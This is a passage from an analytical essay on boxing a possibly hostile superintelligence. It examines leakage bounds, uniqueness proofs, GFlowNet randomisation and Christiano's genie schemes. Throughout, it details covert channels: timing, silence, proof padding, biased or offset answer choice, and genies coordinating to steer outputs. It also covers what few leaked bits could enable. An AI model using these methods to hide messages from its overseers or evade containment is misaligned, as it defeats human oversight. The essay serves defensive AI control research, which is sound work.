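The operators also have to choose carefully which answers to treat as equivalent. If they treat too few as equivalent, some leakage remains, but if they treat too many as equivalent, normalization may replace a good answer with a bad one. For example, if the top left corner needs weatherproof paint and only the red paint is weatherproof, the colours are not interchangeable. The checker should therefore test the exact bytes of the normalized answer that will leave the box, rather than the version the system submitted.

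Where normalization is too hard, Dalrymple would keep the answer in the box and let people query it, for instance by asking for the next action. The user has to prove that the reply to each query would be the same for all equivalent answers. In the puzzle, if colour names don't matter, a user could ask whether the top left and bottom right corners match, but not what colour the top left corner is.

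This arrangement has a difficulty that Dalrymple does not address in the comment. A policy that runs a power grid constantly needs new observations, so information about the world would keep entering the box. Before the first query, the operators would have to remove the system that found the policy, or that system would start to learn about its surroundings.

### Proofs, silence and timing

The bound log₂|*S*| covers only the content of the answer. The system also supplies a proof, may decline to answer, and can influence how long the search takes. Each of these could carry a message even when the answer is unique.

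Proofs are the largest of these channels, because even a unique answer can usually be proved in more than one way. The author of a proof can often reorder the steps or add unnecessary ones. If a reach-avoid supermartingale meets its conditions with some margin, a slightly different function will usually meet them too. A long certificate could therefore hold a long message.

The remedy is to check the certificate inside the box and never release it. A reader of Christiano's post suggested much the same design in 2010, in which the solver would prove that its solution was the shortest, and the filter would check that proof and print only the solution. The drawback is that scientists outside the box cannot examine the proof themselves. They have to rely on the checker, or on several independently written checkers that all run inside.

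Silence is a smaller channel but harder to close, because the operators cannot easily tell a refusal from a genuine failure to find the answer. A system that can give either the unique answer or nothing has two options, so it can convey up to one bit per question. Over twenty questions that is 20 bits, enough to pick out one entry from a list of about a million. In general, the bound per question becomes log₂(|*S*| + 1).

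The system could also choose which answers the operators receive by withholding the others. If the operators ask a hundred questions and one happens to have a harmful answer, the system could answer only that one.

Uniqueness suggests a partial defence. Any two systems that answer the question must give the same answer, so the operators can put the question to several independently built systems and release the answer if any of them finds it. One system's silence then has no effect unless all the others also fail or stay silent. The operators must not reveal which system succeeded, since that would open another channel.

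A system can convey more information by choosing when to answer than by choosing only whether to answer. If it may answer at any point within ten minutes and an observer notes the time to the nearest second, there are 600 possible times plus silence, which allows about 9.2 bits even though the answer is unique. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a filter that accepts messages only during a fixed period, such as the first ten minutes, and always reports the result exactly when that period ends. The observer then learns only whether an answer came.

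### The cost of proving that there is no other answer

A program can confirm that a colouring of the square is correct by checking its four sides. It has to rule out all the alternatives to confirm that no other colouring qualifies, or that none ranks higher. There are only 81 ways to colour four corners with three colours, so it can try them all. A map with 100 regions has 3¹⁰⁰ colourings, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many to try, so the proof would need a shortcut.

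Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that a shortcut always exists. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. One such setting, called an assignment, proves that the answer is yes. When the answer is no, there is no known kind of proof that is short for every formula, and most researchers in the field believe that none exists.

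Proving that an answer is unique is at least as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. For any formula, one can write a question whose correct answers are the word "pass" and every assignment that makes the formula true. "Pass" is the only correct answer exactly when no assignment works. So if every unique answer had a short proof of its uniqueness, every formula with no solution would have a short proof that it has none.

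Greater intelligence does not remove this obstacle, because the proof is long as well as hard to find. Readers discussed this in the comments on Christiano's post, using the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They observed that a program could establish that a given proof of the hypothesis was the shortest by testing every shorter text, though one of them added that this becomes impractical beyond about 2⁷⁰ texts. Christiano agreed, but he thought there was probably no proof that the given proof was the shortest that an arbiter could check, however clever the genie that supplied it, because any such proof would be too long.

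Interactive proofs are a possible way around the problem of length. The checker sends the solver a series of random challenges, and a false claim has only a tiny chance of passing all of them. Computer scientists have known since about 1990 that a fast checker can use this method to confirm that a formula has no solution, so it could also confirm that no answer ranks above the one submitted. But the known methods can require an enormous amount of computation from the solver, and they give a very high probability rather than certainty. The solver also must not be able to predict the challenges. In a deterministic box, the checker could generate them from a secret number that the operators supply with the other inputs.

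Some practical problems are much easier, such as dividing a fixed load among several power stations. If the cost of each extra megawatt at every station rises steadily with its output, and the only other constraints are limits on what each station can produce, there is exactly one cheapest way to divide the load, and a short calculation proves it. The operators still have to fix the number of decimal places and the rounding rule, or the system could use the last digits to send a message.

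If the system cannot prove that its answer is unique, the answer stays in the box. This requirement may rule out a large share of the questions people would want a superintelligence to answer.

### Christiano's genies

The core of the uniqueness argument is older than Dalrymple's comment. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a post linked from Dalrymple's 2023 list, Christiano suggests asking a boxed AI for a "unique and verifiably correct answer" and looking at the output only if it passes verification. He also says that a problem with several solutions lets the AI influence people by choosing which one to give. Dalrymple adds a request for a proof of uniqueness and a step-by-step procedure for questions with more than one answer.

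Christiano's next post dealt with questions that have many answers and no proof of which comes first. He imagined a brilliant bottled genie that hates humanity but cares even more about being released. The owner can free or destroy it, and can summon new genies at will. Any valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the owner let out might also contain a threat, so a filter checks the genie's proof and reports only whether it passed.

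The owner asks the first genie for a proof of length 1, a second genie for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0, or with 1 if that fails, and finds each later digit in the same way. The owner frees the genies that succeed and destroys those that fail. The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the genies could find, and if they were honest, none of them had any choice over which proof it was.

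This takes about two questions for every digit. Christiano also described a faster version, which needs about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion. The owner finds the right length by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, then adds random constraints that each rule out half of all possible proofs. If a million proofs qualify at first, 20 constraints leave about one. The owner uses a similar halving search to find how many constraints to add, and the filter then lets one whole proof through.

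Both versions depend on the genies admitting when they have a proof. The filter checks every proof, so a genie cannot fake a success, but it can fake a failure by withholding its proof. If several genies did this at the right moments, they could steer the owner towards a proof that contained their message. Christiano argued that no genie would accept destruction to help the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, replied that genies in similar situations could predict one another's choices and coordinate without any contact. Christiano defended the scheme for a while but later added a note to the post conceding that it "doesn't work at all".

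Like one reader before him, Dalrymple starts by asking only questions with unique answers. If the checker requires a proof that no other answer qualifies, the genie can withhold the answer but cannot get a different one accepted. Dalrymple therefore does not need to know what the genie wants or whether it fears punishment. However, he needs a proof that may be impossibly long, and Christiano's scheme was meant to work without one.

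*How to safely use an optimizer* also relies on random constraints, but its method does not need a unique answer. The idea is that outputs highly optimised for some hidden purpose have to be rare, so a random subset of all outputs will probably contain none of them but still include some acceptable ones. The operators accept only answers from that subset. Suppose a million designs meet the specification and ten of them contain a deliberate trap. If each design has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being in the subset, about 20 designs remain, and the chance that they include any of the ten is about 1 in 5,000. This protects well against rare traps, but not against a fault that most of the acceptable designs share, like the one in Christiano's lethal cancer cures.

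## Questions with many acceptable answers

Normalization can't always reduce a question's acceptable answers to one. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, concedes in the October 2024 comment that most real-world problems have many strategies that satisfy the specification equally well but behave differently. For example, two plans for restoring a power grid might both keep every line within its limits, but one starts with the northern hospitals and the other with the southern ones. A sorting program can't treat them as the same plan, so the system can convey one bit by choosing between them.

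A system that repeatedly chooses among acceptable answers can quickly send many bits. Dalrymple's comment appeared beneath *proveably safe self driving cars*, a LessWrong post that proposes putting a small verified program between an untrusted driving system and the car's controls. The program would block any manoeuvre that broke formal rules, such as those on following distance and right of way. Suppose the rules always allow two speeds and the driving system chooses between them ten times a second. It can then send 864,000 bits a day without breaking a rule. Dalrymple's box avoids the worst of this because the superintelligence doesn't drive the car. It provides a fixed policy and can send information only through its choice of that policy, though the number of acceptable policies may still be enormous.

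### Querying a hidden answer

The interactive box mentioned earlier, where users can only query a hidden solution, requires a proof for every query. Write *q*(*a*) for the reply to query *q* when the solution is *a*, and *a* ~ *b* when two solutions behave identically in use. The proof must establish that:

If *a* ~ *b*, then *q*(*a*) = *q*(*b*).

A request for the next action has a unique answer almost automatically, because two policies that behave identically take the same action in the same situation. A request for the largest weight in the network would not, because equivalent networks can have different weights. The user needs proof that the answer is unique because a careless question might extract a detail in which the system hid something.

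The replies still depend on which class of behaviour the system chose. If there are 1,024 classes, queries can reveal at most 10 bits about that choice, however many are asked. Three yes-or-no queries reveal at most 3 bits, so operators who need to know only a little about a solution can keep the rest of it hidden. But a policy that runs a power grid answers a query at every step and may soon reveal the entire choice. The 10-bit limit also holds only if the system commits to a solution before the first query. If it could switch solutions in response to the questions, each reply could carry a new message.

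### A budget in bits

Dalrymple next proposes proving an upper limit *N* on the number of behaviourally different answers, which limits leakage to log₂ *N* bits. He wants total leakage to be very low for every receiver that might act on a message, and he names humans, insecure computer systems and the synthesis of biological sequences. He suggests that "maybe 2 bits per day is okay" but doesn't say how he arrived at the figure.

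Two bits a day come to 730 bits a year, or about 91 bytes, enough for one short sentence in ordinary computer text. A good compression program needs only one or two bits per letter of English, so a system that spread a compressed message over the year might send a whole paragraph. The same limit would also allow either one answer a day from four possibilities or one answer a month from 2⁶⁰, about a billion billion.

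The operators don't need an exact count, because an overestimate is safe. The easiest way to get one is to count every answer the format allows. A form with 20 fields and 8 settings for each has at most 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ possible answers, whatever the specification requires. That is 60 bits, which would use up a month's budget. With only 2 settings per field, the limit falls to 20 bits, or ten days' budget, but the coarser form may exclude all the good designs.

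The limit on the complexity of plans in Dalrymple's 2023 list works in much the same way. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ files of at most *n* bits, so a cap on file size also caps leakage, though very loosely for neural networks. A one-megabyte policy contains 8 million bits, which is about 11,000 years' budget at 2 bits a day. To meet the budget, the operators would need to prove a much tighter limit, *N*, on the number of networks that satisfy the specification and behave differently from one another. If *N* = 1, this is the proof of uniqueness, with all its difficulties. A larger *N* may be easier to prove but would allow more leakage.

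Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, relies on the answer format alone in his design for a low-bandwidth oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. People write a short list of possible answers in advance, and the system picks one, so the length of the list limits the leakage. Armstrong also wants to score each answer separately, so that the system gains nothing from a plan that runs over many questions. His approach requires no proof about the number of acceptable answers, but the oracle can't produce a design that its operators hadn't already thought of. Dalrymple's proposal is meant to produce such designs, though he uses a similar restriction in one example, in which robots install solar panels and talk to people only through "a highly structured script".

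### Drawing the answer at random

Often there are too many acceptable answers for any useful budget. Dalrymple then wants the choice to be random rather than up to the system. He calls this entropy regularization. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, and regularization here means training the system to keep its choice as unpredictable as the specification allows.

The tool he has in mind is a GFlowNet, short for generative flow network. This is a model that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward:

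P(*x*) = R(*x*) / (sum of the rewards of all objects)

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the object with the highest reward. A GFlowNet should produce an object with reward 2 twice as often as one with reward 1. If every answer that passes the checker has reward 1 and every other answer has reward 0, a perfectly trained GFlowNet produces each acceptable answer equally often.

A hostile system might favour some answers anyway. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far its actual probabilities P are from the intended ones Q:

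D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) log₂ [P(*x*) / Q(*x*)]

Suppose there are 1,024 equally good answers and the system draws only from 64 of them. Each of the 64 then has a probability of 1/64 instead of 1/1,024, which is 16 times too high, so the divergence is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The system can use those 4 bits to send a message. The 1,024 answers can be split into 16 groups of 64, and the system can send any of 16 messages by choosing which group to draw from. A receiver who knows the groups can read the message from a single answer.

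A slight bias conveys much less. If the system draws from one half of the answers 60 percent of the time instead of 50, the divergence is about 0.03 bits per answer, so a thousand answers can convey at most 29 bits. In general, if every set of probabilities the system could use undetected is within *d* bits of Q, the system can't convey more than *d* bits per answer on average. Dalrymple proposes to use as Q the centroid of all correct behaviours, a kind of average that is as close as possible to all of them. In the example, the centroid is the uniform distribution.

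A random draw also usually gives a typical answer, whereas the tiebreakers described earlier tend to pick an extreme one.

The random numbers have to come from outside the box, and Dalrymple specifies "certified randomness", meaning numbers with evidence that nobody chose or predicted them. They also have to stay secret, which he doesn't mention. If the answers are numbered from 0 to 1,023 and the operators send in a random number *r*, they expect answer *r* in return. The system can send a message *m* by returning answer *r* + *m* instead, starting again from 0 after 1,023. Every answer is still equally likely, so the divergence is zero. Anyone who knows *r* can subtract it and read all 10 bits of the message, but without *r* the answer is completely random whatever the message was. So either the operators must never publish or reuse *r*, or a trusted program must make the final draw.

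Dalrymple says he has not worked out all the details. He mainly lacks a way to establish the divergence. He hopes for either a sound bound (a proven limit) or a PAC ("probably approximately correct") estimate, which would be close to the true value with high probability.

The divergence would be very hard to estimate from samples alone. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable answers and a system used only half of them, chosen to look like a random selection, the divergence would be 1 bit. Until an answer repeated, the samples would look just as they would if the system used the whole set, and the first repeat would typically take around 2⁵⁰ samples, or a million billion. The bound would have to come from a proof about how the system works, and nobody yet knows how to write such a proof for a large neural network.

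Dalrymple would also use divergence to judge a policy's effects on the world. He wants the policy's outcomes to stay close to the possible futures in which the ordinary course of events happens to meet the goal. If the goal is a full reservoir, those futures still differ in where people live and what they grow. A policy that fills the reservoir and also determines where people live and what they grow would have a high divergence and a heavy penalty.

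### Penalising complicated plans

In a May 2024 comment, Dalrymple conceded that designs could contain hidden messages and gave GFlowNets a second purpose, which was to reduce that risk. He expected that enough fine-tuning with a GFlowNet objective would bring the risk to an acceptable level by penalising complicated descriptions and heavy bias among equally complicated ones.

Suppose the reward halves with each extra bit in a plan's description. A plan with 20 unnecessary bits is then about a million times less likely than the same plan without them. There are about a million ways to fill those 20 bits, so padded plans would still appear, but any particular message would be very rare unless the system biased the draw.

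A commenter replied that a system can also manipulate people by leaving information out, which adds no complexity. The commenter doubted that reducing any simple quantity makes a system safe unless it is reduced so far that the system does nothing useful. The same penalties would probably remove helpful features that nobody had thought to ask for.

The point about omission is a good objection to the complexity penalty. It is weaker against a divergence bound, because leaving something out is also a choice among outputs, and the bound would count every such choice. But the bound doesn't exist yet, so the commenter was right to call the argument hand-waving.

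Dalrymple said in the same comment that he would like to fund a "sleeper-agents-style experiment" on the question by the end of 2025. The name refers to work Anthropic published in 2024, in which researchers trained language models to misbehave in response to a trigger and found that safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. A version for engineering designs might train a model to hide messages in irrelevant details, then apply the GFlowNet objective and check whether any messages remain.

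No results from such an experiment seem to be public as of October 2026, and Dalrymple's recent comments as davidad don't mention one. No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give the divergence bound he hoped for. Even a successful experiment would be weaker than a guarantee, and the commenter summarized what it could show as "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe."

### Limiting what the solver knows

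In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), the engineer Eric Drexler applies minimum description length (MDL) to the solver instead of the answer. He would ask an AI system that can improve other AI systems to make one as small as possible without losing its general ability to learn. The smallest learner wouldn't contain any vocabulary, because vocabulary is bulky and easy to teach later. It also couldn't guess the missing words, because nothing in mathematics or logic indicates whether its users speak Chinese or English.

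People then teach each copy of this learner only what it needs for one speciality, such as designing hypersonic aircraft. Each new task can start from the same saved state, so a specialist remembers nothing from earlier tasks. For larger jobs, Drexler would connect several specialists and have a separate one talk with users.

A solver with no language or memory would find it harder to compose hidden messages. It couldn't write a persuasive paragraph without language, however many bits it had available, and without memory it couldn't keep track of how much of a long message it had sent. Drexler suggests storing finished designs in a standard, compact form, which is close to Dalrymple's normalization. He also notes that "needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded", so nobody has to recognise a harmful plan to get rid of it.

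However, Drexler assumes that the shrinking happens before any system is hostile, with developers going back to an early, harmless version and starting from there. Dalrymple's leakage limits are supposed to work even if the boxed system is already malicious. Drexler also says that his techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because narrow specialists could together have broad and dangerous abilities. He expects it will sometimes be extremely hard to judge how much a system can infer from what people teach it.

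### The cost of reducing leakage

Another commenter beneath *proveably safe self driving cars* doubted that removing the last of the leakage would be practical, because methods of this kind usually multiply the computing time by something like log(1/ε), where ε is the remaining leakage. That factor grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The commenter thought that about one bit per sentence might remain in practice, or 1,000 bits in a text of 1,000 sentences. The operators could then rule out a hidden message of one gigabyte but not a small one. Nobody had answered this in the thread by August 2026.

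The commenter's formula is less discouraging than the conclusion, because a logarithm grows slowly. Reducing the leakage from half a bit to a millionth of a bit would multiply the work by only about 20, and some random sampling methods do behave this way. But the operators also have to confirm that the leakage is low, which takes more work. Detecting a bias worth ε bits takes roughly 1/ε sample answers, so confirming a millionth of a bit would take about a million. If each sample required a new search by a superintelligence, the commenter's pessimism would be justified.

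A thousand bits would also exceed Dalrymple's budget, since they amount to 500 days' allowance. But his box is supposed to release not essays but policies and designs, and it isn't clear what leakage per sentence means for those.

A guarantee against very large messages would still help by stopping a system from smuggling out a full copy of itself, if the copy took up many gigabytes. It might not stop the system from sending instructions for building a successor. Drexler points out that deep learning systems can have compact specifications, even though training fills them with large amounts of data. A few kilobytes might describe a learning method, and someone outside could supply the computers and the data.

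### What a few bits can do

How much harm a short message can do depends on what the receiver already has. DNA has four letters, so a system limited to 2 bits a day can specify one letter a day, or 365 a year. The smallest known viruses have about 1,700 letters, so sending a full sequence to a machine that simply builds what it receives would take more than four years. But if an accomplice already has four candidate sequences, 2 bits are enough to specify which one to use.

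*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) develops this point, starting from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which sends a bill to the program's owner and can hide some of the data in the amount billed. Lampson advised reducing the capacity of any such channel that could not be removed.

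Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on information need not limit harm when the sender and receiver are both strategic. If both know which fact about the customer would do the most damage, such as a particular diagnosis, they don't need to spend any bits on agreeing what to send. The program sends only "yes" or "no". In his account, a leakage limit supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

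1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the information content of the most harmful fact.

This is a conceptual argument, with no theorem or experiment of its own. It also concerns secrets about a customer, whereas a system in Dalrymple's box should know almost nothing about its operators. The system could instead leak the result of its own reasoning. A bare signal to start an attack would add little, because conspirators could use any public event as their cue, such as the next full moon. A bit is more valuable if it answers a question that the receiver can't, such as whether a certain weapon would work.

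With that change, the argument applies to the bit budget. Dalrymple assumes that the system may be strategic, so the first condition fails. The third also fails, because the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most 1 bit and the budget allows 2 bits a day. The remaining condition concerns shared knowledge. A system that had learned only from Go would share little knowledge with an accomplice, but a planner with a detailed world-model would have all of physics and chemistry in common with anyone outside, and a system trained on human writing would have far more.

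Schroeder de Witt adds that a channel's capacity can't be reduced to zero while the system remains useful. Unique answers are an exception, at least for their content. In his version of Lampson's problem, the customer can check only that the bill is roughly plausible, so many amounts would pass. If a price list fixed the amount exactly, the program could give only that amount. A perfectly random draw would also reduce the leakage to zero, if the random numbers stayed secret.

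Where some leakage remains, he recommends limiting the harm directly. Dalrymple's specification does this for a plan's effects if the world-model describes them. It doesn't cover what an accomplice might do after reading a message in the plan, and a specification strict enough to cover every possible reader would probably reject almost every plan.
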